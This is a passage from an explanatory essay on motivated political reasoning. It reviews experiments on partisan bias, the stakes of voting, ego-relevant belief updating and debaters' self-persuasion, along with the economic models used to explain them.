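If people misread a table because percentages are hard, a diagram might help more than a lesson in statistics. Yu and Opfer tested this with 1,000 American adults, using the skin cream and gun control puzzles. Half the puzzles appeared first as tables. The others appeared as two lines of equal length, one for each group, with one colour for the cases that got better and another for those that got worse. With the lines, readers could compare the proportions without dividing 223 by 298.

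With the lines, 56% of people answered correctly, compared with 43% with the table. People given the table did worse than chance because the shortcuts misled them. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with guns, so they seem to have made the data clearer rather than reduced political bias in particular. A later section describes attempts to improve accuracy on such puzzles by paying people for correct answers.

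Yu and Opfer found no motivated numeracy when they classified people by their politics. But when they classified people by what they had expected the skin cream or the gun ban to do, numeracy did help people more if the correct answer matched their expectations. This was true for skin cream, which is not a partisan issue, as well as for guns. About 57% of those who saw the skin cream puzzle had expected a new cream to make rashes worse.

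This suggests that prior beliefs may produce what looks like political loyalty. But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and numerate people did *worse* than others on the versions where rashes or crime fell, which neither Kahan's theory nor common sense would lead us to expect. Until someone replicates the result, it is better evidence that expectations matter than that numerate people hold to their expectations more strongly than others do.

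### Bias and skill

Partisans tend to interpret data in their own side's favour. Most of these experiments found this, including several by researchers who rejected the rest of Kahan's account. The tables about COVID-19 are an important exception, and the 9-point gap in the large American study is modest. Some of that gap may come from prior beliefs that a single survey question doesn't fully capture.

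As a general rule, skill at reasoning probably does not increase political bias. The original evidence that it does was imprecise, and the effect did not reappear in the study best designed to find it. There may be exceptions on subjects where able people hold stronger opinions, as they did about science in the European quiz. But the evidence that skill reduces bias is also weak. Helen is more likely than Joe to read a table of crime figures correctly, whichever side it supports, but her hopes may still affect her answer about as much as his affect his.

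## Why might a false political belief pay?

Helen might read tables of crime figures more fairly if a mistake about handguns harmed her personally. Several economists, psychologists and philosophers think this difference in consequences explains much of the contrast between the friends' two conversations. Being wrong about a restaurant means eating a bad meal, but a person loses almost nothing by being wrong about national policy and may lose friends by being right.

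### The price of a mistake

Suppose that Owen has a one-in-four chance of deciding where the four friends eat, and that a bad choice would waste the $20 he spends on dinner. Suppose also that he would be $10,000 better off if the better candidate won the next presidential election, and that his vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it. The figures are imaginary, but they show how far apart the stakes can be:

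$$\frac{1}{4} \times \$20 = \$5 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \$10{,}000 = \$0.001$$

On average, backing the wrong restaurant costs Owen $5, while backing the wrong candidate costs him a tenth of a cent. The odds behind the second figure are realistic for some voters. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that voters in a few closely contested states each had about a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the 2008 election, while the average American's chance was about one in 60 million. Owen's opinion about handguns matters even less, because it affects the election only if it changes his vote.

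Since the 1950s, economists have used sums like this to explain why voters know so little about politics. Studying a policy takes hours and brings the reader practically no benefit, so it can make sense to remain ignorant. But this "rational ignorance" does not explain why Joe resists evidence that Marta gives him for nothing over dinner. For that, he must get something out of the belief itself. If the belief is worth $b$ to him, $p$ is the chance that his mistake decides the outcome, and $L$ is what he would then lose, he gains from a false belief whenever

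$$b > p \times L$$

To leave him better off, a false belief about the restaurant would have to be worth more than $5 to him, but a false belief about the election would only have to bring him a moment's satisfaction or an approving nod from his brother.

This calculation counts only the voter's own losses, but many voters also care about other people. If the better candidate would make each of 330 million Americans $100 better off, the total benefit would be $33 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election would be worth $3,300. If Owen valued a stranger's dollar at even a hundredth of his own, he would have $33 at stake, more than the price of his dinner. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs* that even an altruistic voter gains very little from being well informed, but this seems to depend on how altruistic the voter is and how close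 the election is.

*Moral Bias in Large Elections* argues that voters give less weight to self-interest when one vote is unlikely to matter, so large electorates should be more likely than small ones to choose what voters consider the morally better option. But an unselfish voter may still take little care over the facts, because the harm from her mistake falls mostly on strangers and she will never find out that she caused it.

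### Beliefs that feel good

The economist Bryan Caplan calls his version of the argument "rational irrationality". In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, he argues that people are more irrational when their mistakes do them less harm. A surgeon might like to think that he operates just as well when drunk, but acting on this belief would bring lawsuits and drive away patients. He can safely vote on the basis of equally silly beliefs about economics.

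Caplan's own example is protectionism, the policy of shielding domestic firms from foreign competition. Suppose that it makes every voter $1,000 poorer, but that believing in it gives each of them $10 worth of satisfaction. Believing in it pays as long as

$$-1000p + 10 > 0$$

which is true whenever a voter has less than a 1% chance of deciding the result. Everyone therefore votes for protectionism, and everyone ends up $990 worse off. Caplan compares this to air pollution, which hardly matters when one person causes it but can make life miserable when millions do.

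Caplan argues that ignorance alone can't explain what voters believe. People who merely lacked information would have no firm opinion and would be grateful to anyone who informed them. Their mistakes would also vary in direction and largely cancel out. But in a 1996 survey discussed in his 2006 essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, 47% of the public thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the American economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists thought it was no reason at all. Caplan suggests that blaming foreigners feels better than blaming ourselves.

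The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman replied that most people have never heard the economists' arguments, which are far from obvious. If so, many people could make the same mistake because they share the same first impression. Caplan granted that some of his students change their minds as soon as they hear an argument, but said that others get angry.

Friedman's objection is good. The survey shows that the public and economists disagree in a consistent direction, but it doesn't show that people would be more accurate if their mistakes harmed them more. Confidence without knowledge is also weak evidence of a motive, since psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand even zips and flush toilets. The anger is harder to explain as ignorance. But even if Caplan is right about the public's shared mistakes, comfort alone doesn't explain why Democrats and Republicans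 find such different beliefs comforting.

### Beliefs that keep friends

Kahan argues that a false political belief can help people remain in good standing with others who share their values. An ordinary citizen's opinion about guns changes no policy, so its main use to him is to express which group he belongs to. Kahan therefore says that politically motivated reasoning can be "perfectly rational" for the individual. It causes trouble when everybody does it. In 2012, he and several colleagues described a conflict between each person's interest in agreeing with those close to them and everyone's interest in policies based on the best available science.

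Caplan welcomed Kahan's work in a 2016 post on Econlib but disagreed with his remark that such reasoning reflects too much rationality. Caplan argued that someone who reasons well only when it helps his cause is not rational enough. Kahan uses "rational" to mean that a belief serves a person's interests, while Caplan means that it fits the evidence. Joe's belief about handguns could serve his interests very well and still go far beyond his evidence.

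The writer Kevin Simler explains the same idea with an analogy in *Crony Beliefs*, an essay on his blog Melting Asphalt. A property developer hires the mayor's nephew, who is hopeless at the job, and keeps him because the firm needs the mayor's permits. Simler thinks that people keep some beliefs for similar reasons. "Merit" beliefs are useful because they help people act successfully, while "crony" beliefs, which may still be true, are useful because of the impression they make on others. Simler is glad to have a merit belief corrected, for example when a neighbour tells him that his daughter's football match starts at five and not at six. But people tend to protect crony beliefs from criticism, advertise them and avoid betting on them.

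Simler also suggests, tentatively, that social incentives cause all our biggest errors in thinking. The Wason task is an obvious counterexample, since most people fail it even when alone, with nobody to impress. Some of his supporting evidence is also weaker now. An appendix, *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, includes the backfire effect, which later researchers mostly failed to find.

In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams argues, more cautiously, that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to reward them for it, and that others often do reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He applies this to identity-protective cognition and to the flattering beliefs people hold about themselves.

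The psychologists Jay Van Bavel and Andrea Pereira proposed an "identity-based model" of political belief in 2018. In their model, the goal of being accurate competes with other goals that a party can serve, including belonging, having status and feeling morally right. When these other goals together matter more to someone than accuracy, she tends to believe what suits her party. If the model is right, researchers could reduce bias by making accuracy matter more to people or by satisfying the other goals another way. But unless researchers measure beforehand how much each goal matters to a person, the model can explain almost any answer she gives.

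All these writers agree that people should reason better when they have more to lose. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues this most directly in *The Irrational Idea That Humans Are Mostly Irrational*, an essay carried by Government Executive. He thinks people are "at their stupidest" in national politics because their opinions have no effect and serve mainly to show whose side they are on. When people buy a house or choose a restaurant with friends, he says, they make arguments, listen and sometimes change their minds. He says they also do this in local politics, such as at a town meeting about where to put a stop sign.

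The arithmetic supports his distinction. Suppose that 101 people are voting on a local bypass, that the right decision is worth $2,000 to Marta, and that each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote either way. They will split evenly about 8% of the time, leaving her vote to decide the result, so voting the right way rather than the wrong way is worth about $160 to her on average. She may also be able to persuade some of the others.

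But Bloom's only evidence is his own experience, and people do make mistakes when they have something to lose. The philosopher David Estlund, who also replied to Caplan's essay, pointed out that consumers and voters are the same people, and that a drinker may believe Guinness is good for him because he would like it to be. Having something to lose may discourage wishful thinking, but it doesn't give people information they lack. Some of the London commuters described earlier had been making a worse journey every day, probably without any wish to believe in their usual route.

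### Answering alone and answering as a voter

In *Democrats and Republicans disagree about Covid-19 facts* (Nieman Lab, 2020), the economists Andrea Robbett and Peter Hans Matthews describe experiments testing whether people become more partisan when their answers matter less. In the first experiment, Democrats and Republicans answered multiple-choice questions about politics, such as how much the average global temperature had changed. Some answered as individuals and earned a bonus if they were right. Others voted in small groups and earned a bonus if most of their group was right. A voter could therefore choose the answer that favored her party and still earn the bonus if most of her group answered correctly.

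In *Partisan bias and expressive voting*, Robbett and Matthews (2018) found that people gave more partisan answers when they answered as voters than when they answered as individuals. Individuals were far more likely to answer correctly when the truth was awkward for their party. This difference between voters and individuals seemed larger among Republicans than Democrats. Giving voters free information, which sometimes challenged their party's view, reduced the partisan gap and increased the number of correct answers. When voters had to pay for the information, most chose to stay uninformed. This looks more like rational ignorance than a determination to avoid the truth.

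The difference between voters and individuals is good evidence that the consequences of a mistake affect what people say, but weaker evidence that they affect what people believe. If people answer more accurately as soon as their own answer counts, many of them must already have had some idea of the truth, and the voters among them were answering to support their side. The votes were anonymous, so nobody could have rewarded or punished the voters. Whatever satisfaction they got was private, which fits Caplan's account better than one based on keeping friends.

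Robbett and Matthews got a different result in a second experiment, in spring 2020, when they asked more than 600 Americans about the COVID-19 pandemic. One question was how many tests the United States had done per million people, given that Italy had done about 3,000. The right answer was between 100 and 2,000. This time, a voter earned the bonus if at least five people in a group of nine were right. The table shows how many said that the United States had done at least as many tests per million as Italy, the answer most favourable to the Trump administration.

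| | Answering as a voter | Answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 34.2% | 33.7% |
| Democrats | 14.2% | 12.6% |

The gap was about 20 percentage points among voters and 21 among individuals. Most of these people apparently believed what they said. Their beliefs may still have been biased, because they could have formed them in the weeks before, when being wrong had no consequences for them. A later bonus can't make people recall a number they never learned. But the two sides might equally have heard different things, and Robbett and Matthews suggest that conflicting information early in the pandemic allowed separate accounts to take hold.

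Neither experiment comes close to the stakes of a national election. In a group of nine, one vote decides the result if the other eight split evenly. If each of them is as likely to be right as wrong, the chance of this is

$$\binom{8}{4} \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^8 = \frac{70}{256} \approx 27\%$$

The chance of casting the deciding vote falls to about 14% if each of the other voters is 70% likely to be right. Voting in the pandemic experiment therefore reduced the reward for accuracy to perhaps a quarter or an eighth of its full value, while a national election reduces it to almost nothing. People might be much more partisan in a national election, or they might already have been as partisan as they get in the experiment.

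### How an incentive could change a belief

Joe can't decide to believe that handguns prevent murders just to please his family. Joshi imagines offering people a billion dollars to believe that the earth is flat, with a mind-reading machine to check. Most would fail to earn the money. Caplan's theory also seems to require people to know roughly how much a false belief will harm them, but anyone who knew exactly how wrong a belief was could hardly keep believing it.

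The usual answer is that incentives affect how people search for and judge evidence. Joe can build the kind of reasonable case Kunda described without knowing the truth. He only has to check unwelcome arguments more carefully than welcome ones. If he chose restaurants this way, he might learn to be more careful after a few bad dinners, but he has no similar experience to learn from when he is wrong about gun laws.

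One experiment that Kahan describes shows how this might work. Participants saw the credentials of a distinguished scientist, such as a professor of meteorology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a doctorate from Harvard. Half of them learned that he considered climate change a serious risk, and half that he did not. Participants were much more likely to call him an expert if he took the position most common among people who shared their outlook. A participant could protect her belief about the climate by deciding whose opinion counted. Or she might have doubted him only because his view surprised her, a possibility that a later section considers.

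People don't have to produce these arguments themselves. *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (Williams, 2022) describes markets in which people compete to supply justifications for what others want to believe, in return for money or social rewards. Its main example is political media. If Joe can find a confident commentator who argues that Marta's study is worthless, he can reject it without much skill or effort. This may be one reason less numerate people are about as biased as numerate ones.

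If incentives work by shaping what people habitually notice and which sources they trust, people probably don't recalculate the stakes each time a subject comes up. Joe might keep reasoning about guns in his usual way even when a mistake would seriously harm him. A later section discusses whether people reason better when their errors have worse consequences.

It is also unclear why Joe would need to believe what his family wants to hear, when he could just say it. Joshi replies that people are good at telling whether someone is sincere, and that saying one thing while thinking another is uncomfortable. The first reply is doubtful. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled many experiments in 2006 and found that people told lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Joe's family may do better, having known him all his life. Simler adds that one small lie is easy, but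 a complicated one is hard to keep up for years in front of several audiences. It is easier for Joe to believe what he says, and safe enough if the belief never affects anything he does.

Some people pretend to hold false political beliefs, as Robbett and Matthews's first experiment suggests. Others probably start by repeating what their friends say and come to believe it because they never hear a good argument against it.

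### Do friends punish the wrong opinion?

The four friends disagree about handguns and still have dinner together, so disagreement can't always carry a serious social penalty. The account works only if Joe fears losing someone's approval, perhaps his hunting family's, and this fear is strong enough to affect what he believes.

Stories of such punishment are common. Simler retells one from the economist Russ Roberts, whose colleague argued at a picnic that minimum wage laws can do harm, and the others on the blanket edged away from him. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after saying that humans were causing climate change, though he had also angered voters by supporting a bank bailout. Supporters care about a politician's opinions in any case, so his defeat is weak evidence of what would happen to Joe.

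There is less experimental evidence. *Partisan Political Beliefs and Social Learning* (Robbett, Colón and Matthews, 2022) cites two studies by Mark Pickup, Erik Kimbrough and Eline de Rooij in which partisans gave up some of their own money to follow their party's norms and punished fellow partisans who broke them. This shows that people will enforce loyalty at some cost to themselves, but not necessarily that they will punish someone for an unusual belief about a fact, because a person can break a party's norms without holding such a belief.

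Friends can't punish an opinion they don't know about, either. Sharad Goel, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts compared the political opinions of Facebook friends in 2010 with what the friends thought each other's opinions were. Friends often didn't know that they disagreed. This may mean that dissenters keep quiet out of fear, but it also suggests that many of them could believe what they liked without losing friends. Mistaken fears can still affect people, though. Joe may have misjudged his family, as the Princeton students described earlier misjudged each other.

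Robbett and colleagues looked for the wish to conform in a different way. They asked 1,140 partisans five true-or-false questions, including whether there was evidence of voter fraud in Georgia in the 2020 election, and paid 25 cents for each correct answer. Before answering, participants could choose to see either how five other people had answered or a computer's answer that was right 55%, 75% or 95% of the time. The five people came from the participant's own party, the other party or both, depending on the participant's experimental group. Anyone who mainly wanted to agree with her party should have chosen to see its members' answers even when the computer was more reliable.

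Few people did so. When the computer was barely better than a coin toss, most participants chose to see the answers of their own party or a mixed group, while fewer than 40% wanted to see those of the other party. When it was right 95% of the time, fewer than 13% consulted other people at all. Participants seem to have treated their own side mainly as a source of information, and they trusted it a good deal. When most of the five fellow partisans they saw had given a wrong answer that was awkward for their own party, they still went along with it two-thirds of the time. Yet those with access to the weak computer, most of whom asked other people instead, were no more accurate than people who answered without any help. With the best computer, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points.

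This counts against the idea that partisans mainly want to conform, but only in a setting where conforming had no reward. Participants' friends would never see their answers, and each correct answer earned money. At a family lunch, Joe's relatives hear what he says, and he earns nothing for being right. The experiment does suggest that people may adopt their group's beliefs for a less cynical reason, because they think its members are usually right.

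### Cheap beliefs that stay accurate

People aren't biased about every question on which a mistake would do them little harm. Joe loses nothing if he is wrong about the distance to Jupiter, but Democrats and Republicans don't argue about it. In the inequality given earlier, $p \times L$ is close to zero, but so is $b$, because no particular answer brings him comfort or approval. He may well not know the distance, but he has no reason to resist a correction.

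Kahan expects politically motivated reasoning only where a position on some fact has become a badge of membership in a group. Joshi gives three conditions for such beliefs: mistakes do the individual very little harm, other people care what he believes, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. A belief about the distance to Jupiter doesn't meet the second condition. A belief about the Thai restaurant doesn't meet the first or the third, because Owen could check it by tasting the fish and would have a bad meal if he was wrong.

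Other astronomical beliefs do meet all three conditions. In Galileo's Italy, it was dangerous to defend the claim that the earth goes round the sun. In a 2012 survey, 39% of Americans agreed that the universe began with a huge explosion, but 60% agreed when the question began with the words "according to astronomers". Many people evidently knew what astronomers thought but didn't accept it, some of them probably for religious reasons.

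Adding a second condition makes the account more plausible but also harder to test, because anyone can call a belief a badge once the parties disagree about it. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers have to show that a belief matters to a group before they test whether people reason badly about it, or turn a neutral question into a badge themselves. Michael Macy and colleagues did something close to this in a 2019 experiment that Robbett and colleagues cite. They divided people into separate groups and let them see which party was leaning towards each of a series of unfamiliar proposals. Democrats came to support a proposal in some groups that Republicans supported in others, depending largely on who had expressed an opinion first. Being wrong about a proposal had equally little consequence in every group, so the consequences of a mistake could not have determined which side people took.

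## How do personal status and arguing to win affect belief?

If Joe admits over dinner that Marta's study of handgun laws is sound, he goes against his family's side and also shows three friends that he was wrong. Experiments about politics rarely separate these two reasons not to admit it, because someone who defends a party's position is usually defending their own judgment too. Researchers can study the personal reason alone by giving people news about themselves, or an argument to win, with no party involved.

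### News about yourself

A question is ego-relevant if its answer affects how highly people can think of themselves. Economists usually study such questions with an intelligence test. Participants take the test, estimate the chance that they scored higher than half of the other participants, and then receive hints that are right more often than not. The experimenters tell them how reliable the hints are, and a hint that they did well should count as much as an equally reliable hint that they did badly.

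In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2011) found that 656 students gave too little weight to feedback on their performance in general, but gave good feedback much more weight than bad. Both tendencies were much weaker in a control experiment that had nothing to do with ability. Many students, especially the less confident ones, also preferred not to learn more about how they had done. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, found something similar when people judged their own intelligence and beauty. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their estimates were erratic and took little account of how strong the evidence was. On a neutral question, they treated good and bad news alike.

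Other researchers have often failed to find this. The economist Alexander Coutts compared questions about people's own qualities, questions on which they could gain money, and neutral questions. People responded unequally to the two kinds of hint on all three, so pride can't have been the reason. *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020) lists three studies in which people favoured good news, five in which they treated good and bad news alike, and three in which they gave bad news more weight.

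Comparing a question about oneself with a neutral one doesn't isolate the effect of pride, partly because people may already have a firm opinion of their own intelligence but none about a random number. If people tend to neglect their prior beliefs, or to cling to them, the two questions will produce different results even if nobody is protecting their self-image.

### The same test with a different meaning

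Drobner and Goerg (2024), in *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, avoided this problem by giving everyone the same test and changing only what people thought it revealed about them. In Munich, 419 people solved 15 picture puzzles of a kind common in intelligence tests and estimated their chance of being in the top half. The average estimate was 56%. Half of them then read an article about evidence that IQ predicts income and health, and the other half read one about evidence that IQ tests are not a valid measure of intelligence.

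Everyone then received two hints about their result, each from one of three cartoon messengers. Two of the messengers always told the truth and the third always lied, so a hint was right two times in three. People who had read that the test mattered ended up 4.8 percentage points more confident than the others, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points.

Drobner and Goerg also estimated how much weight each group gave to good and bad hints, using much the same loose version of Bayes' rule as Agranov and Detkova. The last two rows of the table apply these estimates to someone who starts at 50%.

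| | Bayes' rule | Test seems important | Test seems unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a good hint | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Weight on a bad hint | 1 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Confidence after a good hint | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| Confidence after a bad hint | 33% | 42% | 39% |

Both groups reacted too little to the news. But people who thought the test mattered would raise their estimates by 13 points after good news and lower them by only 8 after bad news, while the others would move theirs by about 11 points either way. Prior beliefs can't explain the difference, because the two groups gave similar estimates before reading an article.

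The researchers describe the choice people face with a simple model. Let $\mu$ be the belief that the evidence warrants, $\alpha$ the pleasure of thinking well of oneself, $M$ the prize for accuracy and $\beta$ the mental effort of distorting the truth. The belief that suits a person best is then

$$\mu + \frac{\alpha}{M + 2\beta}$$

The articles changed $\alpha$. If people get no pleasure from the answer, the second term disappears and they believe what the evidence supports. A larger prize should shrink the distortion, but not by much if $\beta$ is already large.

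Some participants protected themselves in another way. The more bad hints people happened to receive, the less important they said the test was for success at university and at work. That could be reasonable, since someone with good reason to think she is clever might doubt a test on which she seems to have done badly. But they also reported trying less hard than others with the same score did, and a hint about the result could hardly have changed how hard they had tried. This was most common among people who had otherwise taken the bad news seriously. Similarly, Joe could accept Marta's figures and then decide that he had never cared much about the murder rate.

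Drobner and Goerg told participants that they would never find out whether they had been in the top half. In an earlier experiment, Drobner had found that people stopped favouring good news when they expected to learn the truth straight away. This finding could matter a good deal in politics, where people may never find out who was right.

### Pleasant news and flattering news

People may lean towards flattering news just because it is pleasant. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020) tested this with over 1,500 people, using the method described earlier, in which people judge messages about whether the truth is above or below their own guess. One question asked what percentage of children with a form of leukaemia survive for at least five years. A higher percentage is better news, but it is not about the person guessing.

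Participants rated good news of this kind 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, which is practically no difference. They rated a message 8.5 points more likely to be true if it said they had done better at a task than they thought, and 5.3 points more likely if it suited their party. The 8.5-point estimate is imprecise, so it doesn't show that pride biases people more than party loyalty does. But both seem to affect belief in a way that pleasure alone does not. This fits poorly with Caplan's idea that people hold false political beliefs because they feel good, unless the good feeling has to be about themselves or their side.

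### Choosing feedback that is easy to misread

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose who gives them feedback. Castagnetti and Schmacker imagine a student choosing between two supervisors. Both praise good work, but one criticises poor work and the other says nothing about it. The second supervisor's silence also signals that the work is poor, but it is easier to overlook than criticism.

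In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 216 people chose between two sources of feedback. For some, the feedback was about whether they were in the top half on an intelligence test. For others, it was about whether a random number was in the top half of a set of four. One source gave both good and bad news clearly. The other gave good news clearly, but its bad news was a grey ball with no explanation. People whose score or number was in the bottom half were twice as likely to draw a grey ball as those in the top half. Participants earned money for accurate estimates, so choosing this less informative source was a mistake. Even so, 36% chose it when the feedback was about intelligence, compared with 17% when it was about a random number.

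Some of them may have wanted less information. But participants also chose between two equally informative sources, one that used grey balls for bad news and one that used them for good news. With random numbers they had no clear preference, and 47% chose the source that used grey for bad news, but 74% chose it with the intelligence test.

Another 229 people could not choose their source. Those who got bad news about their test through grey balls gave it a weight of 0.24, half the weight they gave to good news. When the bad news was explicit, people weighted good and bad news about equally. Confusion about the grey balls can't alone explain the low weight, because people who received them about a random number gave them a weight of 0.94.

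Castagnetti and Schmacker suggest that this explains the mixed results, since people can flatter themselves only if the feedback is open to interpretation. That fits Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for what they want to believe. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Drobner and Goerg's messengers told people plainly which half they were in, and those who cared about the test still discounted the bad news.

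### A few cents on one answer

Someone can also want an answer for reasons that involve neither pride nor a group. In Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, 193 students at Purdue University judged which of two urns, X or Y, a computer had picked. They saw one ball from the urn, but there were two possible explanations of what its colour meant. In one problem, a coin toss decided whether the urns came from cart A or cart B:

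| | Purple balls in urn X | Purple balls in urn Y | Chance of urn X after a purple ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% | 74% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% | 29% |

Cart B has more purple balls overall, so it explains a purple ball somewhat better. A Bayesian weighs both carts and arrives at 49%. Someone who picks the explanation that fits best and ignores the other arrives at 29%. Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesians and 33 as "best-fit" reasoners. The remaining 28 mostly stayed with their prior beliefs.

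Each student did one set of problems with no reason to prefer either urn, and another in which they earned about 13 cents extra whenever the computer had picked urn X. This payment didn't depend on their answer, and they could still win a larger prize for accuracy. Even so, the extra payment raised the best-fit reasoners' confidence in urn X by 8.4 points. The Bayesians' confidence rose by only 0.5 points, and the average for all students rose by 1.7.

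Qiao's explanation is that a slight preference can change which story seems to fit best. A best-fit reasoner who switches from cart B to cart A changes their answer from 29% to 74%, whereas someone who considers both carts changes theirs only a little. Six of the seven students whose answers to this problem were closest to the best-fit ones made roughly that jump. Joe might do something similar if he read that murders had fallen after a change in the gun laws, and that the police had been reorganised in the same year. If he considers only one explanation at a time, a slight preference can be enough to determine which one he accepts.

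The 8.4-point figure comes from only 33 people and may be too high. Qiao identified them from their answers in the set without a preferred urn, and in most of the problems the best-fit answer gives urn X a low probability. Qiao may have included some students because they happened to give low answers in that set, when they would have given higher ones next time anyway. The overall effect of 1.7 points doesn't have this flaw, but it is small.

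Earlier results on financial interests also conflict. In *Belief updating*, Barron varied how much money people would get if a claim was true, and found that they followed Bayes' rule fairly well. But his participants had only one explanation of the evidence to consider. Qiao also cites a 2011 study by Guy Mayraz in which people's beliefs leaned towards the outcome that paid them more, especially when they were less certain. By contrast, in a 2025 experiment on flattering feedback, Hu and Papadokonstantaki found that people favoured good news most when they knew exactly how accurate it was, and not at all when its accuracy was ambiguous. So researchers don't yet know how much ambiguity people need before their wishes affect their beliefs.

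### Arguing a side chosen at random

In all these experiments people considered the evidence alone, whereas Joe and Marta are trying to persuade each other. To find out how trying to persuade someone affects belief, researchers need people who want to win but did not choose their side, such as competitive debaters. For *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two in person in Munich and Rotterdam and two online.

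At these tournaments, the organisers announce a motion and randomly assign each team to support or oppose it. One motion was that the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement was regrettable. Debaters have 15 minutes to prepare without doing any research, and then debate for about an hour. The researchers surveyed them on the first day before they knew any of the motions, just before each debate, and just after it, before the judges announced the result.

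Each survey measured belief in several ways. Debaters gave the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. One statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the border-free Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. In the surveys around each debate, debaters also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. This measured how strong they thought the case was rather than how well they expected to speak. Accurate answers to both kinds of question improved their chance of winning a cash prize. They also divided a sum of up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

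On the first day, debaters who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation they no longer did:

| Gap between the two sides, in percentage points | Just before the debate | Just after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the supporting side | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the supporting side's case | 5.9 | 7.9 |

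The post-debate confidence figure comes only from the online tournaments, where the gap before the debate was 6.9 points. Chance could explain any change in either gap. The two sides divided the money in almost the same way before the debate and slightly differently afterwards. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the gap in factual beliefs remained the next day.

These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation each, and much smaller than those in most laboratory studies of the same thing. But a quarter of an hour on a randomly assigned side moved debaters' factual beliefs at least as much as their politics did. Debaters whose own political leanings matched a motion were 4.6 points more inclined than others to believe the facts that supported it. Most of these students leaned left, however, and the political difference would probably be larger among the general public.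 Their politics also affected how they divided the money much more than their assigned side did.

Debaters know that the draw is not evidence for either side, so learning their side gave them no good reason to change their minds. Preparation seems to have changed which arguments they had in mind. They could think of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other, as the argumentative theory would predict. This imbalance accounted for about 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. They apparently judged the case by the arguments they had, without allowing for having looked mostly for arguments that supported their own side.

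It's less clear that wanting to win caused this. People who spent 15 minutes listing arguments for one side as a dull exercise might become just as one-sided, and the study had no such group. Von Hippel and Trivers theorize that people deceive themselves to be more convincing. Consistent with this, debaters scored slightly higher when they already believed what their side needed, but the result was weak enough that it may have been chance.

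### Why argument and money did not help

After the hour of debate, people at the online tournaments could think of more arguments for the opposing side, with the average rising from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters on the factual questions also narrowed, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many people had argued against their own politics, so nothing kept reinforcing their political leanings, whereas they had to keep defending their assigned side until the end. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore think that disagreement lasts when people continue to have a reason to persuade others.

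In the online tournaments, the researchers also varied the prize for accuracy between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, which may be a real improvement or chance. In Drobner and Goerg's equation, if money were the only thing restraining people ($\beta = 0$), a prize ten times as large would cut the distortion to a tenth, but the gap in factual beliefs did not shrink.

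The larger prize may not have been much of a reason to be careful. Under the scoring rule, someone who moves a probability away from her honest estimate by a distance $d$ loses, on average,

$$d^2 \times \text{prize}$$

A gap of 8 points between the sides means each had moved about 4 points, or 0.04. That reduces a debater's expected winnings by 0.8 cents for a €5 prize and 8 cents for a €50 prize. Some people moved much further and lost more, but a typical debater had little to gain from reconsidering her answer. She may also have thought she was already accurate, in which case no prize would have helped her find her mistake.

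Knowing about the bias may not help much either. Judges at the online tournaments, who were experienced debaters, predicted a 10.5-point gap between the two sides' factual beliefs, but the actual gap was 7.8 points. Among debaters with above-average experience, the gap was less than half as large as among the rest, but they were just as overconfident in their side's case.

### Losing face

Debaters might have stuck to their side after the debate because they didn't want to admit defeat to the researcher. Schwardmann and colleagues doubt this, because the debaters were willing to list more arguments for the opposing side than they had before the debate. The gap between the two sides had also opened before anyone made a speech. Similarly, people who discounted bad news about their intelligence did so on a computer, with no friends watching. These experiments are mostly about people's opinions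 of themselves and don't show how much others' opinions matter.

Older experiments suggest how taking a position affects a person's later judgments. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgment gave in to the others much less often, even when nobody else would see what they had written. Commitment made them more accurate because the others were wrong, but it would have made them less accurate if the others had been right.

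Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger studied political opinions in 1989. Among people who expected to justify their views to someone else, those who had not yet stated an opinion tended to think about the issue in a more balanced way, unless they knew what their audience believed and could agree with it. Those who had already stated an opinion mostly thought of reasons why they were right. This resembles Kunda's finding that accountability helps only when people know about it before they see the evidence. By the time Marta mentions her study, Joe has probably told the table what he thinks, so having an audience may make him defend his opinion harder.

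None of this isolates the effect of the fear of looking foolish. To do that, researchers would need to have people state the same opinion either publicly or privately, show them all the same evidence, and then measure their beliefs in private. The measurement needs to be private because someone who refuses to back down in front of friends may still have changed his mind.

### Arguments as soldiers

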